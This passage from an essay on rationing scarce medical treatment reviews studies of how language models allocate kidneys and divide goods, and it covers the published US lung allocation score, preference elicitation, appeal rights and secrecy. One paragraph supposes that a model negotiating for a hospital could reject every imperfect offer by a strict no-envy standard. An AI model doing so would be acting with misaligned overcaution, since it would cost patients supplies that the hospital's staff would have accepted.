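A second test used eight types of patient, who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission). The 289 human respondents usually put age first, but some combinations of heavy drinking and cancer could outweigh youth. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. These models gave one trait strict priority, much as leximin gives strict priority to the worst-off person.

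It is hard to tell which distributive principle these choices reflect. The descriptions did not say how long each patient would live with the kidney, so choosing the younger one could fit either expected benefit or fair innings. In a third set of cases, which did include the expected gain in years, models gave that gain more weight than people did and gave less weight to time on the waiting list, which looks utilitarian. But they also gave more weight to how many hours a patient would work after the transplant, which is close to the ranking by social worth that Savulescu and colleagues warned against.

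Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026) presented the study as a comparison with human doctors. But the respondents had no specified medical training, according to Fetzer's article *Who gets the kidney?* (Penn State University, 2026).

### When models toss a coin

Dickerson and colleagues repeated the first test and added the option of flipping a coin. People used it in most scenarios, but the models rarely did. Replacing the coin-flip option with statements such as "both patients are too similar" made little difference overall.

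*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), a later paper by three of the same researchers, found almost the opposite. It tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, some both with and without extended reasoning. The two patients who needed a kidney had the same prognosis and differed only in that one had smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs before the diagnosis. Models chose to decide at random in 82.6% of trials, whereas 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit.

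The models rated the other patient as responsible. In a related test, they put such patients' responsibility for their own behaviour at 4.43 out of 5, almost the same as people's 4.42. But they rated it more unfair to use that behaviour to allocate the kidney, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with people's 3.9. The researchers also collected written reasoning from five models. Among answers that rated the patient highly responsible but still chose a lottery, nearly all acknowledged the responsibility and then appealed to fairness. These explanations may not be accurate, but they fit the ratings.

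The models gave the kidney to the patient without the habit in 24.2% of trials when the other patient had known the risk, and in 7.5% when that patient had no easy way of finding out. People's answers hardly changed between the two cases. A luck egalitarian would find these results odd, because the models' choices depended more than people's on whether a patient was responsible, yet the models chose against responsible patients less often.

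Hosseini and colleagues attribute the conflict with the kidney study to differences between the patients. In the kidney study, age, health and dependents gave models a reason to choose, whereas in the later study the two patients differed only in blame. The wording of the third option explains little of the conflict. In a smaller test, models chose that option 79.3% of the time when it was worded "decide randomly" and 73.5% when it was worded "flip a coin".

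This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also used mostly different models. Testing the newer models on the older cases would show how much of the change comes from the patients. The format of the conversation also matters, since random choices fell from 83% to 64% when the researchers asked each question in a fresh chat instead of after a series of similar ones.

The averages also hide differences between models. When asked to explain their choices, GPT-5.5 chose the lottery in every trial, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini chose it in 41% of trials. A hospital that switched to a cheaper model from the same company could therefore change who gets a kidney.

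### Does "justice" mean equal division?

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, on 208 cases. Each case required a choice between two of four values: autonomy, helping the patient, avoiding harm, and justice. The models had to answer "A" or "B" without giving reasons. Every model favoured justice, choosing it in 57% to 70% of the cases where it was an option. Most of those choices fell under what the researchers call equality, meaning equal distribution of resources.

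The definition of equality concerns whether a therapy costing perhaps $2 million a year is justifiable when it takes a disproportionate share of a limited budget. A utilitarian might also refuse the therapy, because the money would do more good elsewhere. The result therefore shows that models often protect the budget from one patient's very large claim, but not that they value equal shares for their own sake.

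The study also found that the odds of the GPT models favouring autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was. But the dilemmas also differed between the two groups. Of the GPT models' 357 responses to dilemmas involving justice, 324 concerned committees and only 6 concerned individuals. The models may therefore have favoured autonomy less often in committee cases because the alternative was justice. A cleaner test would change only the decision-maker in each case.

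Some of the same researchers found much less agreement between models in another study. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 clinical dilemmas to 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and to 25 American doctors, and estimated the weight each model gave to the same four values. The weights varied considerably between models, and most models fell within the doctors' range. Here the prompt told the model to answer as an experienced doctor advising a patient, and the model could write freely. Both results could be right if models favour justice when effectively advising a committee on a budget, and have more varied priorities when advising a patient.

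### Finding an equal division and recognising one

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide goods fairly among people. In one problem, the models had to divide three items and 5 units of money among three people who valued the items differently.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
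| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If each person gets the item with their own number and the money goes to person 2, everyone ends up with 45. In an earlier study, 55.1% of people proposed this division. GPT-4o proposed it in 8% of its answers, Gemini in 2%, and the other two models never did.

Equality can conflict here with another kind of fairness, freedom from envy. The equal division leaves person 3 envious, because they would rather have item 1. Giving the money to person 3 removes the envy but makes the division unequal, at 45, 40 and 50. Across the problems without money, models produced envy-free divisions much more often than equal ones. When the prompt did not ask for fairness, they tended to maximise the total, as a utilitarian would.

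The results changed when the researchers offered a menu of possible divisions. GPT-4o then chose the equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 70% of the time in four of them. Both models could apparently recognise and favour an equal division but had trouble finding one. Their explanations suggest this was because they often handed out items one at a time to whoever valued them most, which rarely leads to equality. Gemini and Llama seldom chose the equal division even from the menu, so difficulty with the calculation can't fully explain the results.

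An unequal allocation may reflect a preference for efficiency or a failure to find a better allocation, which makes it harder to infer a principle from a model's answers. All four models date from 2024, and stronger ones may fail this way less often.

### Judging one's own share

A model might also act for a patient, or for a hospital competing for supplies, and have to decide whether an offer is good enough. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 150 people on this kind of question. Each participant played one of four pirates sharing ten items of treasure. In one example, the whole treasure is worth $236 to the participant, who receives $73 worth. The share is proportional because it exceeds a quarter of the total, which is $59, but the participant may still envy another pirate.

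The study includes GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model in any of these experiments. None of them covers a model released after September 2026. The table shows how often people and some of the models judged their share fair. In the second column, the researchers counted refusing to swap as judging the share fair.

| | Asked whether the share is acceptable | Asked whether to keep it or swap |
|---|---|---|
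| People | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4 | 63% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30% | 26% |

Most models were stricter than people. They usually accepted an envy-free share but often rejected one that met only a weaker standard. People accepted that weaker kind of share about half the time. The models with the most advanced reasoning agreed with people less than the much smaller Phi-4 did. Models took most swaps that would benefit both sides. Some people gave up value to help another pirate, but models almost never did.

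The question influenced which standard the models applied. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three of the models. When these models could see only their own share, they mostly checked whether it was at least a quarter of the total. When asked about swapping, they mostly considered their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free.

A strict no-envy standard often cannot be met when goods are indivisible. If a model negotiating for a hospital rejected every imperfect offer, patients could lose supplies that the hospital's staff would have accepted.

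### The same question twice, and a different wording

Chandak and colleagues asked each model every question ten times. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times on 82% of the dilemmas. The doctors were much more divided, and on 24 of the 50 dilemmas no more than 70% of them chose the same option. The models' answers did not vary more on the cases that divided the doctors, so a user who repeats a question to see how confident a model is will learn little about whether the question is controversial.

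Rewording the question is a harder test. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked models to reason as a utilitarian, as a follower of moral rules, or as someone concerned with good character. They posed three versions of a question for each combination of scenario and view, translated the answers into formal logic, and checked each pair of answers for contradictions. Some scenarios set fairness against efficiency. Across the study, the rate of contradiction ranged from negligible to 78%.

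These figures probably overstate the problem for the best current systems, because the study used only three small open models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The versions also described slightly different moral tensions, so a consistent person might sometimes answer them differently. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a model will follow a principle just because the prompt names it.

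### Training models on human choices

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a small set of examples, can change its tendencies. Dickerson and colleagues used choices about who should get a kidney from 132 people, each of whom had judged 40 pairs of patients. They trained four open models on 30 of each person's choices and tested them on the other 10. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, from 58.0% to 76.7%. When people also had the option of tossing a coin, fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 45.2% to 65.8%.

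A simple decision tree trained on the same data predicted 77.6% and 64.4%, so the language model offered little advantage over a method whose rules people can read, at least for cases with only a few recorded attributes.

Fine-tuning also taught the models to toss coins, but usually at the wrong times. More than 60% of their coin tosses came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they failed to toss a coin in more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had. Han and colleagues had similar trouble with the treasure data. Phi-4 improved on some questions mainly by copying the most common human answer, without learning to separate fair shares from unfair ones. Gemma 3 became much less accurate on the questions about swapping. The researchers attribute these problems to the small amount of human data.

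More data may not be enough if accuracy remains the goal. Suppose 70% of people would choose one patient and 30% the other. A model that always predicts the majority choice is right 70% of the time. One that reproduces the split, choosing the first patient in 70% of its answers, matches a randomly chosen person only

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of the time. The score therefore rewards the model for hiding the minority's view.

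### Should a model answer as people do?

Most of these studies treat a difference from human answers as a problem. The best reason for this is that nobody has authorised the model's tendencies. If a health service had debated whether past drinking should count, its rule would have some claim to be followed even by those who disagreed, which a preference that emerged from training does not have. The problem is worse when one model is widely used. Doctors with different priorities will treat similar patients differently, but Chandak and colleagues point out that such a model would apply the same values to all of them. Dickerson and colleagues add that a confident answer can make a disputed choice look settled, which discourages people from challenging it.

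However, it isn't clear which people a model should match, and there may be no single human standard. The kidney respondents were members of the public, mainly from Western countries, and doctors might have chosen differently. People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. The pirates were more than twice as likely to judge a share fair when asked whether it was acceptable as when asked whether they would swap it.

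People's judgments can also be wrong. Respondents held patients who could not have known the risk almost as responsible for their kidney failure as patients who did know it. That judgment is difficult to defend, and a model trained to agree with people would learn to make it too. Hosseini and colleagues say they describe the gap between models and people without endorsing either side. This seems right, since philosophers disagree about whether past behaviour should affect treatment at all.

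A model that matched the whole range of opinion would treat identical patients differently. If doctors split 55 to 45 over a case, the model's recommendation would vary in the same proportion, depending on when someone asked. In effect, it would run a lottery weighted by the popularity of each option rather than by the patients' claims. The model would be more useful if it reported that doctors are divided and explained why. When a hospital has to decide, consistent recommendations are better, as long as the model is applying a rule that the hospital has chosen.

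Human answers are therefore better as a check than as a target. None of these studies varied past health and expected benefit separately, as our four candidates do, so they can't show how much priority a model gives to the worse off. A hospital could test this by giving a model the candidates' forecasts and asking it to choose, with and without a lottery, first for a doctor and then for a committee. If the model chose B for one and C for the other, the hospital would know that the wording of the prompt determined who got treated.

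## How to state the weights and let people challenge them

If a hospital doesn't want the wording of a prompt to decide who gets treated, it has to choose a rule and write it down. American officials did this for donor lungs in March 2023 and published every weight in the rule. Lungs are scarce enough for the rule to matter. In 2024, 3,710 people joined the American waiting list and surgeons transplanted 3,340 lungs from deceased donors, according to *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*.

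### The American lung score

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules for sharing out organs in the United States, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees it. For each donor, a program ranks patients by a composite allocation score. HRSA's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score* explains the formula. A patient gets a rating R between 0 and 1 on each of eight attributes, each attribute has a weight W, and

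score = Σ W × R.

The weights add up to 100. They changed on 7 May 2026.

| Attribute | Weight before | Weight now | Idea behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying on the waiting list within a year | 25 | 23.6 | Priority to the sickest |
| Expected survival in the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 | Total benefit |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.7 | Fairer chances for people few donors match |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 | 4.7 | The same |
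| Height | 5 | 4.7 | The same |
| Joined the list before turning 18 | 20 | 18.9 | Priority to the young |
| Once donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.7 | Reciprocity |
| Distance from the donor hospital | 10 | 15 | Easier logistics |

The score mixes several distributive principles, and the rating scales matter as much as the weights. If d is the number of days a patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant, the urgency rating is

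(25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24.

Someone expected to live half a year gets a rating of 0.17, and someone expected to live about five weeks gets 0.71. Priority therefore rises steeply as death approaches, much as it would under a prioritarian rule that counted only the next year of life. The survival rating increases linearly with expected survival, as a utilitarian would want, but it counts only the first five years, like the British liver score.

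Because the score converts every factor into points, anyone can work out how much of one factor offsets another. An extra year of expected survival within the five-year limit is worth about 4.7 points. Joining the list before age 18 is worth 18.9 points, the same as four extra years. A critic who thinks 18.9 is too high can propose a lower figure.

### Where the weights came from

The previous lung allocation system sorted patients into 36 classes before comparing them individually. A very sick patient 251 nautical miles from the donor hospital could rank below a much healthier one at 249 miles because a class boundary fell between them. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) statistically estimated the weights that best reproduced the old rankings. For adult donors, distance accounted for 81%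 of the score, medical priority for 10%, blood type for 5% and age for 4%. The officials who wrote the old rules had never evaluated them in these terms.

*Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) describes how the network's lung committee chose new weights. In 2020 the committee invited patients, professionals and the public to compare attributes two at a time, using a method called the analytic hierarchy process. If someone says that survival matters twice as much as urgency, and urgency three times as much as distance, their weights are 60%, 30% and 10%. If they also say that survival matters only four times as much as distance, not six, their answers conflict, and the method finds the weights that best fit all the answers.

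The 196 people who took part gave most weight to children, survival and biological disadvantages. They gave little weight to efficiency, except for those who worked for the organisations that recover organs and arrange their transport. Some participants said one year was too short to judge a transplant's success. The committee later extended the period to five years, after statisticians found that they could predict five-year outcomes about as reliably as one-year outcomes.

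The committee then simulated ten sets of weights in two rounds. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used machine learning to show how much pursuing each goal would set back the others. They found, for example, that raising the weight for children above 30% would bring them no further benefit. The network also put a tool online that let people change the weights and see how sample patients moved up or down. The final weights matched one of the ten simulated sets. None of these methods produced the answer by itself, so the committee had to use its judgement, but outsiders can see what it knew when it chose the weights.

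### What happened after 2023

Patients in the most urgent 5% became three times less likely to die on the waiting list than under the system in use before 2017, according to RT, a trade magazine for respiratory medicine. That comparison covers both the new score and an earlier change to the geographic rules. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review, finds that access appears to have improved for short patients, women and some patients with many antibodies, but that people with blood type O remain at a disadvantage. The simulations had not led officials to expect this disadvantage. Neeraj Sinha wrote in 2026 that transplants for type O patients fell unexpectedly after the launch because the new score dropped an old preference for identical blood types. Officials raised the points for type O patients that September.

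A different problem led to the 2026 change. Organ recovery organisations sometimes skip patients on the ranked list, for instance to place an organ before it deteriorates. In October 2025, HRSA reported that skipping had become more common since the score was introduced. The board asked the lung committee for a simpler system, in which organs travelled shorter distances and fewer hospitals appeared near the top of each list.

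According to OPTN (2025), 12 committee members voted to leave the weights alone and monitor the situation, because the skipping had recently declined without any change in the rules. Nine said that if the board insisted on a change, the least harmful option was to raise the weight on distance to 15%, and three abstained. In simulations, this option cut travel by about 100 nautical miles, but children and short patients received somewhat fewer transplants, and deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, though by no more than the margin of error. Three days later, the board adopted the 15% weight as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2 (OPTN, 2025).

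The percentages understate the change, because the board also adopted a steeper scale for distance. By the formulas in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor hospital scored about 1.25 points lower on distance under the old scale than a patient 400 miles away. Three more months of expected survival would have made up the difference. Under the new scale, the difference is 9 points, or nearly two years of expected survival. The weight on distance rose by half, but the extra survival needed to offset those 600 miles rose more than sevenfold. Officials who publish weights therefore need to publish the scales too, preferably with examples like this one.

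Many patients and doctors objected. In comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, two doctors who run a transplant programme in Florida argue that the change hurts older people with scarred lungs, who already lose points for expected survival and may need organs from far away. Sinha wants the old weights back, but adds that if distance must have 15%, the extra five points should all come from the 20 for children. He could make this proposal only because the weights were public.

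HRSA invited comments until 3 July 2026. The emergency measure lapses in May 2027 unless the board adopts it permanently. As of late November, HRSA's news for the network listed no final decision. In 2018, the board approved a plan to use this kind of scoring for other organs too, but HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) reports that the agency told the network to pause related work until it had dealt with the skipping of patients. Lungs are still the only organ with such a score, though one for hearts is under consideration.

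### Learning weights from people's choices

The lung exercise asked people how important each attribute was. Another approach is to ask them to choose between patients and infer the weights from their choices. Freedman and colleagues (2020) did this for kidney exchange in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. In a kidney exchange, patients whose friends or relatives are willing but incompatible donors swap donors with one another. A computer looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, and often finds several that tie.

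The researchers used their survey to choose between those sets. It is the survey about age, drinking and skin cancer that Dickerson and colleagues later used to test language models. The researchers gave each type of patient a weight w and assumed that people would prefer type i to type j with probability

wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ).

If 80% of respondents prefer one patient type to another, the first type's weight is four times as large. In simulations, types with high weights received kidneys more often and types with low weights less often, while the number of transplants stayed at the maximum. This limits how much bad weights can reduce total benefit, but a heavy drinker can still lose every tie.

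We can learn little from choices between two patients about how a rule will affect thousands. Papalexopoulos and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Ethics-by-design*, which grew out of the same kind of work as MIT's analysis for the lung committee. Simulating one policy takes a long time, so they simulate a sample of policies and train a model to predict the results of the others. People can then explore, for example, how many more patients would die on the waiting list if the average journey were shorter. The tool doesn't choose a trade-off, but it lets people without technical training see the options.

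*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) goes further and asks people only about outcomes. Each question had participants compare two sets of yearly outcomes for the whole American heart transplant system. In one comparison, the second option had 692 fewer deaths on the waiting list and 0.7 more life-years per donor, but 55 fewer transplants for people from poor areas. After each answer, the program discarded the weights that didn't fit it and chose a new question to narrow down the rest. It needed about 40 questions per person.

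The 26 participants gave an average weight of 0.37 to life-years gained, 0.28 to survival on the waiting list, 0.12 to the overall transplant rate, 0.10 to transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients, 0.09 to transplants for people from poor areas, and 0.04 to distance. The researchers then trained a policy to maximise the weighted total and compared its results with the best possible with perfect hindsight.

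| | Current rules | Most life-years from each heart | Policy trained on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the best possible weighted total | 66% | 92% | 95% |
| Life-years gained per donor | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| Transplant rate, people from poor areas | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |

As in the team's earlier study of heart matching, most of the improvement over the current rules came from aiming for more life-years. Using the survey made the distribution fairer. The trained policy gave up only about 1% of the life-years and raised the transplant rate for people from poor areas by more than five percentage points.

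The participants came from academic communities, so there is no special reason to use their weights to allocate donor hearts in the United States. They also disagreed with one another, especially about biologically disadvantaged patients, where the standard deviation of the weight (0.16) was larger than its average. The questions also left out much of what earlier sections discussed. They counted every life-year the same whoever gained it, so a prioritarian could favour the worse off only through the two group transplant rates, and the answers cannot be used to estimate anyone's γ.

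### When people disagree about what counts

All these methods begin with a list of attributes or outcomes the researchers have chosen. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney and found that they disagreed about what belonged on the list. Many wanted to count a patient's dependents, but others thought this unfair to people without children. Some would take a record of serious violent crime into account, while others thought it irrelevant or worried about bias in the justice system.

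Even people who accepted the same attribute used it differently. Some cared only whether a patient had any dependents, and others cared only about young children. Half the participants used cut-offs or other patterns that a simple weighted sum can't reproduce. For example, some ignored time on the waiting list until it reached five years, because they thought the danger of dying on dialysis became serious at that point.

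People also gave different reasons for the same choice. Some favoured patients with long waits because those patients were in more danger, some because they had suffered longer, and some because it was their turn. A model trained on their choices would treat these people alike. But if dialysis became much safer, the first group would have less reason to favour long waits, while the third group's reason would not change. Four participants changed their minds during the interview, and six said they were unsure of their judgements.

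Surveys can still be useful, but these problems suggest that officials should ask people which attributes should count before asking how much, record their reasons, and give them time to reconsider. Officials should also report the spread of answers, because an average weight of 0.10 could mean that everybody cares a little or that a few people care a great deal.

### Running the same cases under several rules

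A designer can make the choice easier to judge by applying several rules to the same patients and publishing who would gain and lose under each. Suppose a second course of treatment arrives, so the hospital can treat two of our four candidates.

| Rule | Treated | QALYs gained |
|---|---|---|
| Most QALYs (γ = 0) | B and C | 26 |
| γ = 0.5 | B and C | 26 |
| γ = 1 | A and C | 18 |
| γ = 3 | A and C | 18 |
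| Leximin | A and C | 18 |
| Head count with a threshold of 70 | D and any other | 15 to 23 |
| Equal lottery | Any two | 20.5 on average |

Every rule from plain maximisation to leximin treats C, so people who disagree about γ can still agree on who gets one of the two courses of treatment. They disagree only about whether the other should go to A or B, and the answer changes when γ is about 0.93. Choosing A yields 8 fewer QALYs, but A dies at 20 if B is chosen. The table can also show that a famous dispute makes no difference, since every rule would treat the same people if C's quality weight were 1 instead of 0.6. With only one course, that change would have moved a utilitarian from B to C.

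A hospital could do the same with a year of its past patients. It would choose the rules and values of γ in advance, so nobody could pick them to suit the results. Then it would publish how many people each rule would have treated differently, along with deaths, life-years and treatment rates by age, disability, sex, region and blood type. It should also vary the forecasts within their margin of error, since a difference between two rules means little if a slightly different forecast would reverse it.

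The lung score shows why officials should repeat the test with real results after the launch, since simulated doctors may not behave like real ones. Officials also need to test changes together. Sinha points out that nobody has published an estimate of how the launch, the 2023 correction and the 2026 change together affect type O patients.

### Reasons the losers could accept

People can study such a table and still disagree about whether A or B should live. Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin start from this kind of disagreement. They argued in the 1990s, and in *Setting Limits Fairly* (2002), that if people can't agree on a principle, they need a process that even those who lose can accept as fair. They called it accountability for reasonableness and gave it four conditions:

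- Publicity: the organisation makes its decisions and its reasons public.
- Relevance: the reasons rest on evidence and principles that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting health needs with limited resources.
- Appeal and revision: people can dispute a decision, and the organisation changes its rules when better evidence or arguments come along.
- Enforcement: somebody makes sure that the organisation meets the other three conditions.

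The emergency change to the lung score met some of these conditions better than others. The board streamed its meeting and published the formulas, but it invited public comments only after the vote. Shorter journeys are a relevant reason if they help to get organs to patients in the right order. The committee had replied that the problem was already getting smaller, but board members worried that the improvement would last only as long as people knew that officials were watching. That worry is sensible, but the published summary gives it half a sentence, which is little explanation for patients who may wait longer because of the change. The one-year expiry date is a good example of revision. Enforcement is weaker because HRSA, which oversees the network, also raised the problem that led to the change.

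The most common criticism is that the conditions leave too much undecided. A utilitarian who prefers B and a prioritarian who prefers A can both give reasons that a fair-minded person would accept as relevant. Annette Rid argued in 2009 that Daniels had not made clear how the process would make decisions fair as well as legitimate. The outcome also depends on who counts as fair-minded, and a committee that decides this for itself can dismiss unwelcome views as unreasonable.

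Under this process, however, a hospital could not defend a ranking by saying that its software supplier keeps the formula secret, or that a target variable was convenient. It would have to explain why the patients who lose should accept the rule. If several rules can be justified this way, someone with authority still has to choose one, but Daniels and Sabin can fairly reply that no process could avoid that.

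Another criticism is that appeals favour people with time, education and organised support. The Lung Transplant Foundation and its allies helped nearly 350 people comment on the lung score through a website with a letter template. Patients who never reached the waiting list, perhaps because no doctor referred them, have no comparable campaign. Officials may have to seek out the people who are left out, because opening a comment page won't fix this on its own.

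### What a patient might dispute

"The right to appeal" can mean several things, and an organisation can provide one without the others.

| What the patient disputes | Example from the lung score | What the challenge requires |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | The record has the wrong result for a walking test | Access to the record and a quick way to correct it |
| A forecast | The model underestimates the danger of a rare disease | Results for many similar patients, and an independent test of the model |
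| A decision | The score misses something about this patient, or someone skipped her | An explanation of her rank, and a reviewer with the power to change it |
| The principle | Distance counts for too much | Published weights, their likely effects, and a body that can change the rule |

Factual errors are the easiest to correct, but only if patients can see their data. The British liver review proposed a calculator partly for this reason.

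One patient can seldom prove a forecast wrong. If a model gives her a 70% chance of surviving the year and she dies, the model may still be accurate, since three in ten such patients would be expected to die. The evidence has to come from data on many patients, as it did when researchers found that having cancer raised a patient's predicted survival in the liver score. Patients don't have that data, so the organisation must let outsiders test the model or pay someone independent to do it.

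Appeals against a single decision face two difficulties specific to rationing. The first is that a donor lung doesn't last long enough for a hearing, so the lung system lets doctors ask a review board for extra points before an organ becomes available. The second is that anyone who moves up the list moves somebody else down, and that person isn't there to object. A reviewer who sees only the appellant will tend to be generous. It would be fairer to set written criteria for exceptions, apply them also to patients who didn't appeal, and publish how often each hospital's requests succeed.

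Individual appeals don't help a patient who thinks that distance should not count. Her data may be correct, her forecast accurate and her rank exactly what the rule requires, so there may be no mistake for an appeal to correct. She needs a way to challenge the rule itself, such as a regular public review whose reviewers must answer the objections they receive.

### What European law provides

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, lets people see and correct their data. Under Article 22, an organisation generally may not make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects by automated means alone. Where an exception applies, the organisation must protect the person's rights, normally by letting them contest the decision and have a human review it. People can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

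In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if others rely heavily on it. This limits hospitals' ability to defend a system by saying that a doctor always makes the final decision. In February 2025, in a case about an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract, the court held that people are entitled to an explanation of how the system actually used their data. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough, but it may help to tell the person how different data would have changed the result.

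The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, includes a right to explanation in Article 86. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if a human made the final decision. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential services such as health care, and systems for emergency triage. The Act set this right and most duties on these systems to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027. The postponed part would include the article that defines high-risk systems, so it is uncertain how much Article 86 can help patients before then. A weighted sum that people wrote by hand may also fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

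Both laws mainly help with facts and individual decisions. They can force an organisation to tell a patient that distance lowered her score by nine points, but neither gives her a right to a different weight.

Courts have sometimes gone further when a government kept a system secret. The Dutch government used a program called SyRI to combine data from many agencies and flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government would not reveal the risk model or tell people that SyRI had flagged them. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law that authorised SyRI, because the system was too opaque for anyone to check whether it interfered with private life more than necessary. The same reasoning applies to any public body that wants people to accept a ranking they cannot examine, although SyRI was used to detect fraud, not to ration a scarce good.

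### Tragic choices and the case for secrecy

Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt give the best argument against stating the weights. In *Tragic Choices* (1978), they observe that societies like to say that life is priceless while letting people die for lack of resources. When officials choose openly who will die, they force everyone to see this contradiction. Societies therefore hide the choice, for example by giving it to a jury that doesn't explain its verdicts, or by changing the method whenever people notice the harm it does. Calabresi and Bobbitt also value honesty, so they don't simply recommend hiding the choice, but they think openness can damage values worth protecting.

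Their argument fits what happened in Seattle in the early 1960s, when a committee of local citizens chose who would get dialysis. A 1962 magazine article revealed that the committee considered things like income and church attendance, and many readers were appalled. A decade later, Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for almost everyone who needed it. Publicity had exposed a bad rule, and more people lived as a result, though one could also say it had made the choice unbearable. Keeping the rule secret would have protected the committee rather than the value of life.

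Congress could afford to end the shortage of dialysis, but no amount of money can end the shortage of donor hearts. For organs, the damage that Calabresi and Bobbitt fear might be fewer donors or less trust in doctors. Researchers could look for it by comparing donor registrations before and after a country publishes its weights. Without such evidence, a speculative harm to everyone's values is a weak reason to refuse to tell a patient why she is not getting a lung.

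### Gaming

The Dutch government defended its secrecy partly by saying that people would change their behaviour if they knew what the program looked for. Organ scores have the same problem. In 2012, investigators found that doctors at several German hospitals had falsified records to move their patients up the ranking for livers, for example by reporting dialysis that never took place. After an American rule change in 2018 gave high priority to heart patients on a particular kind of pump, doctors began to use the pump much more often, including on some patients who may not have needed it.

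Secrecy would be poor protection against cheating, because the doctors who register patients have to know which tests to send and would soon work out what helps. It would mainly keep the rule from patients. Designers can instead use measurements that are hard to fake, check a random sample of records, and avoid giving points for treatments that doctors can choose. Some patients can also gain an advantage without cheating. American patients, for example, may register at several transplant centres, which *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* notes is a benefit to those who can afford to relocate. Publishing the rule at least lets other people notice such loopholes and ask officials to close them.

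### Unjust majorities

Surveys can also produce weights that are popular but unfair. A majority might want to put people with a criminal record last, or give little weight to years lived with a disability. Oregon's telephone survey ran into this problem in 1992. Averaging makes it worse for small groups, since people with a rare disease are only a tiny part of any representative sample.

As a safeguard, officials could decide which attributes are allowed before measuring any preferences. Anti-discrimination law already excludes some, and a relevance test like Daniels and Sabin's could exclude others. The survey would then help set the weights on the rest. Officials could also require a minimum treatment rate for each group that the weights might harm, and report the answers of the people most affected separately.

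An exclusion is easier to argue about than an average. If a health service refuses to count dependents, a parent can ask why and get an answer. But if it gives dependents a weight of 0.08 because that was the mean of several hundred replies, it can only tell her that other people said so. Exclusions still move the problem rather than solve it, because somebody has to decide what to exclude, and an expert committee can be as prejudiced as a crowd.
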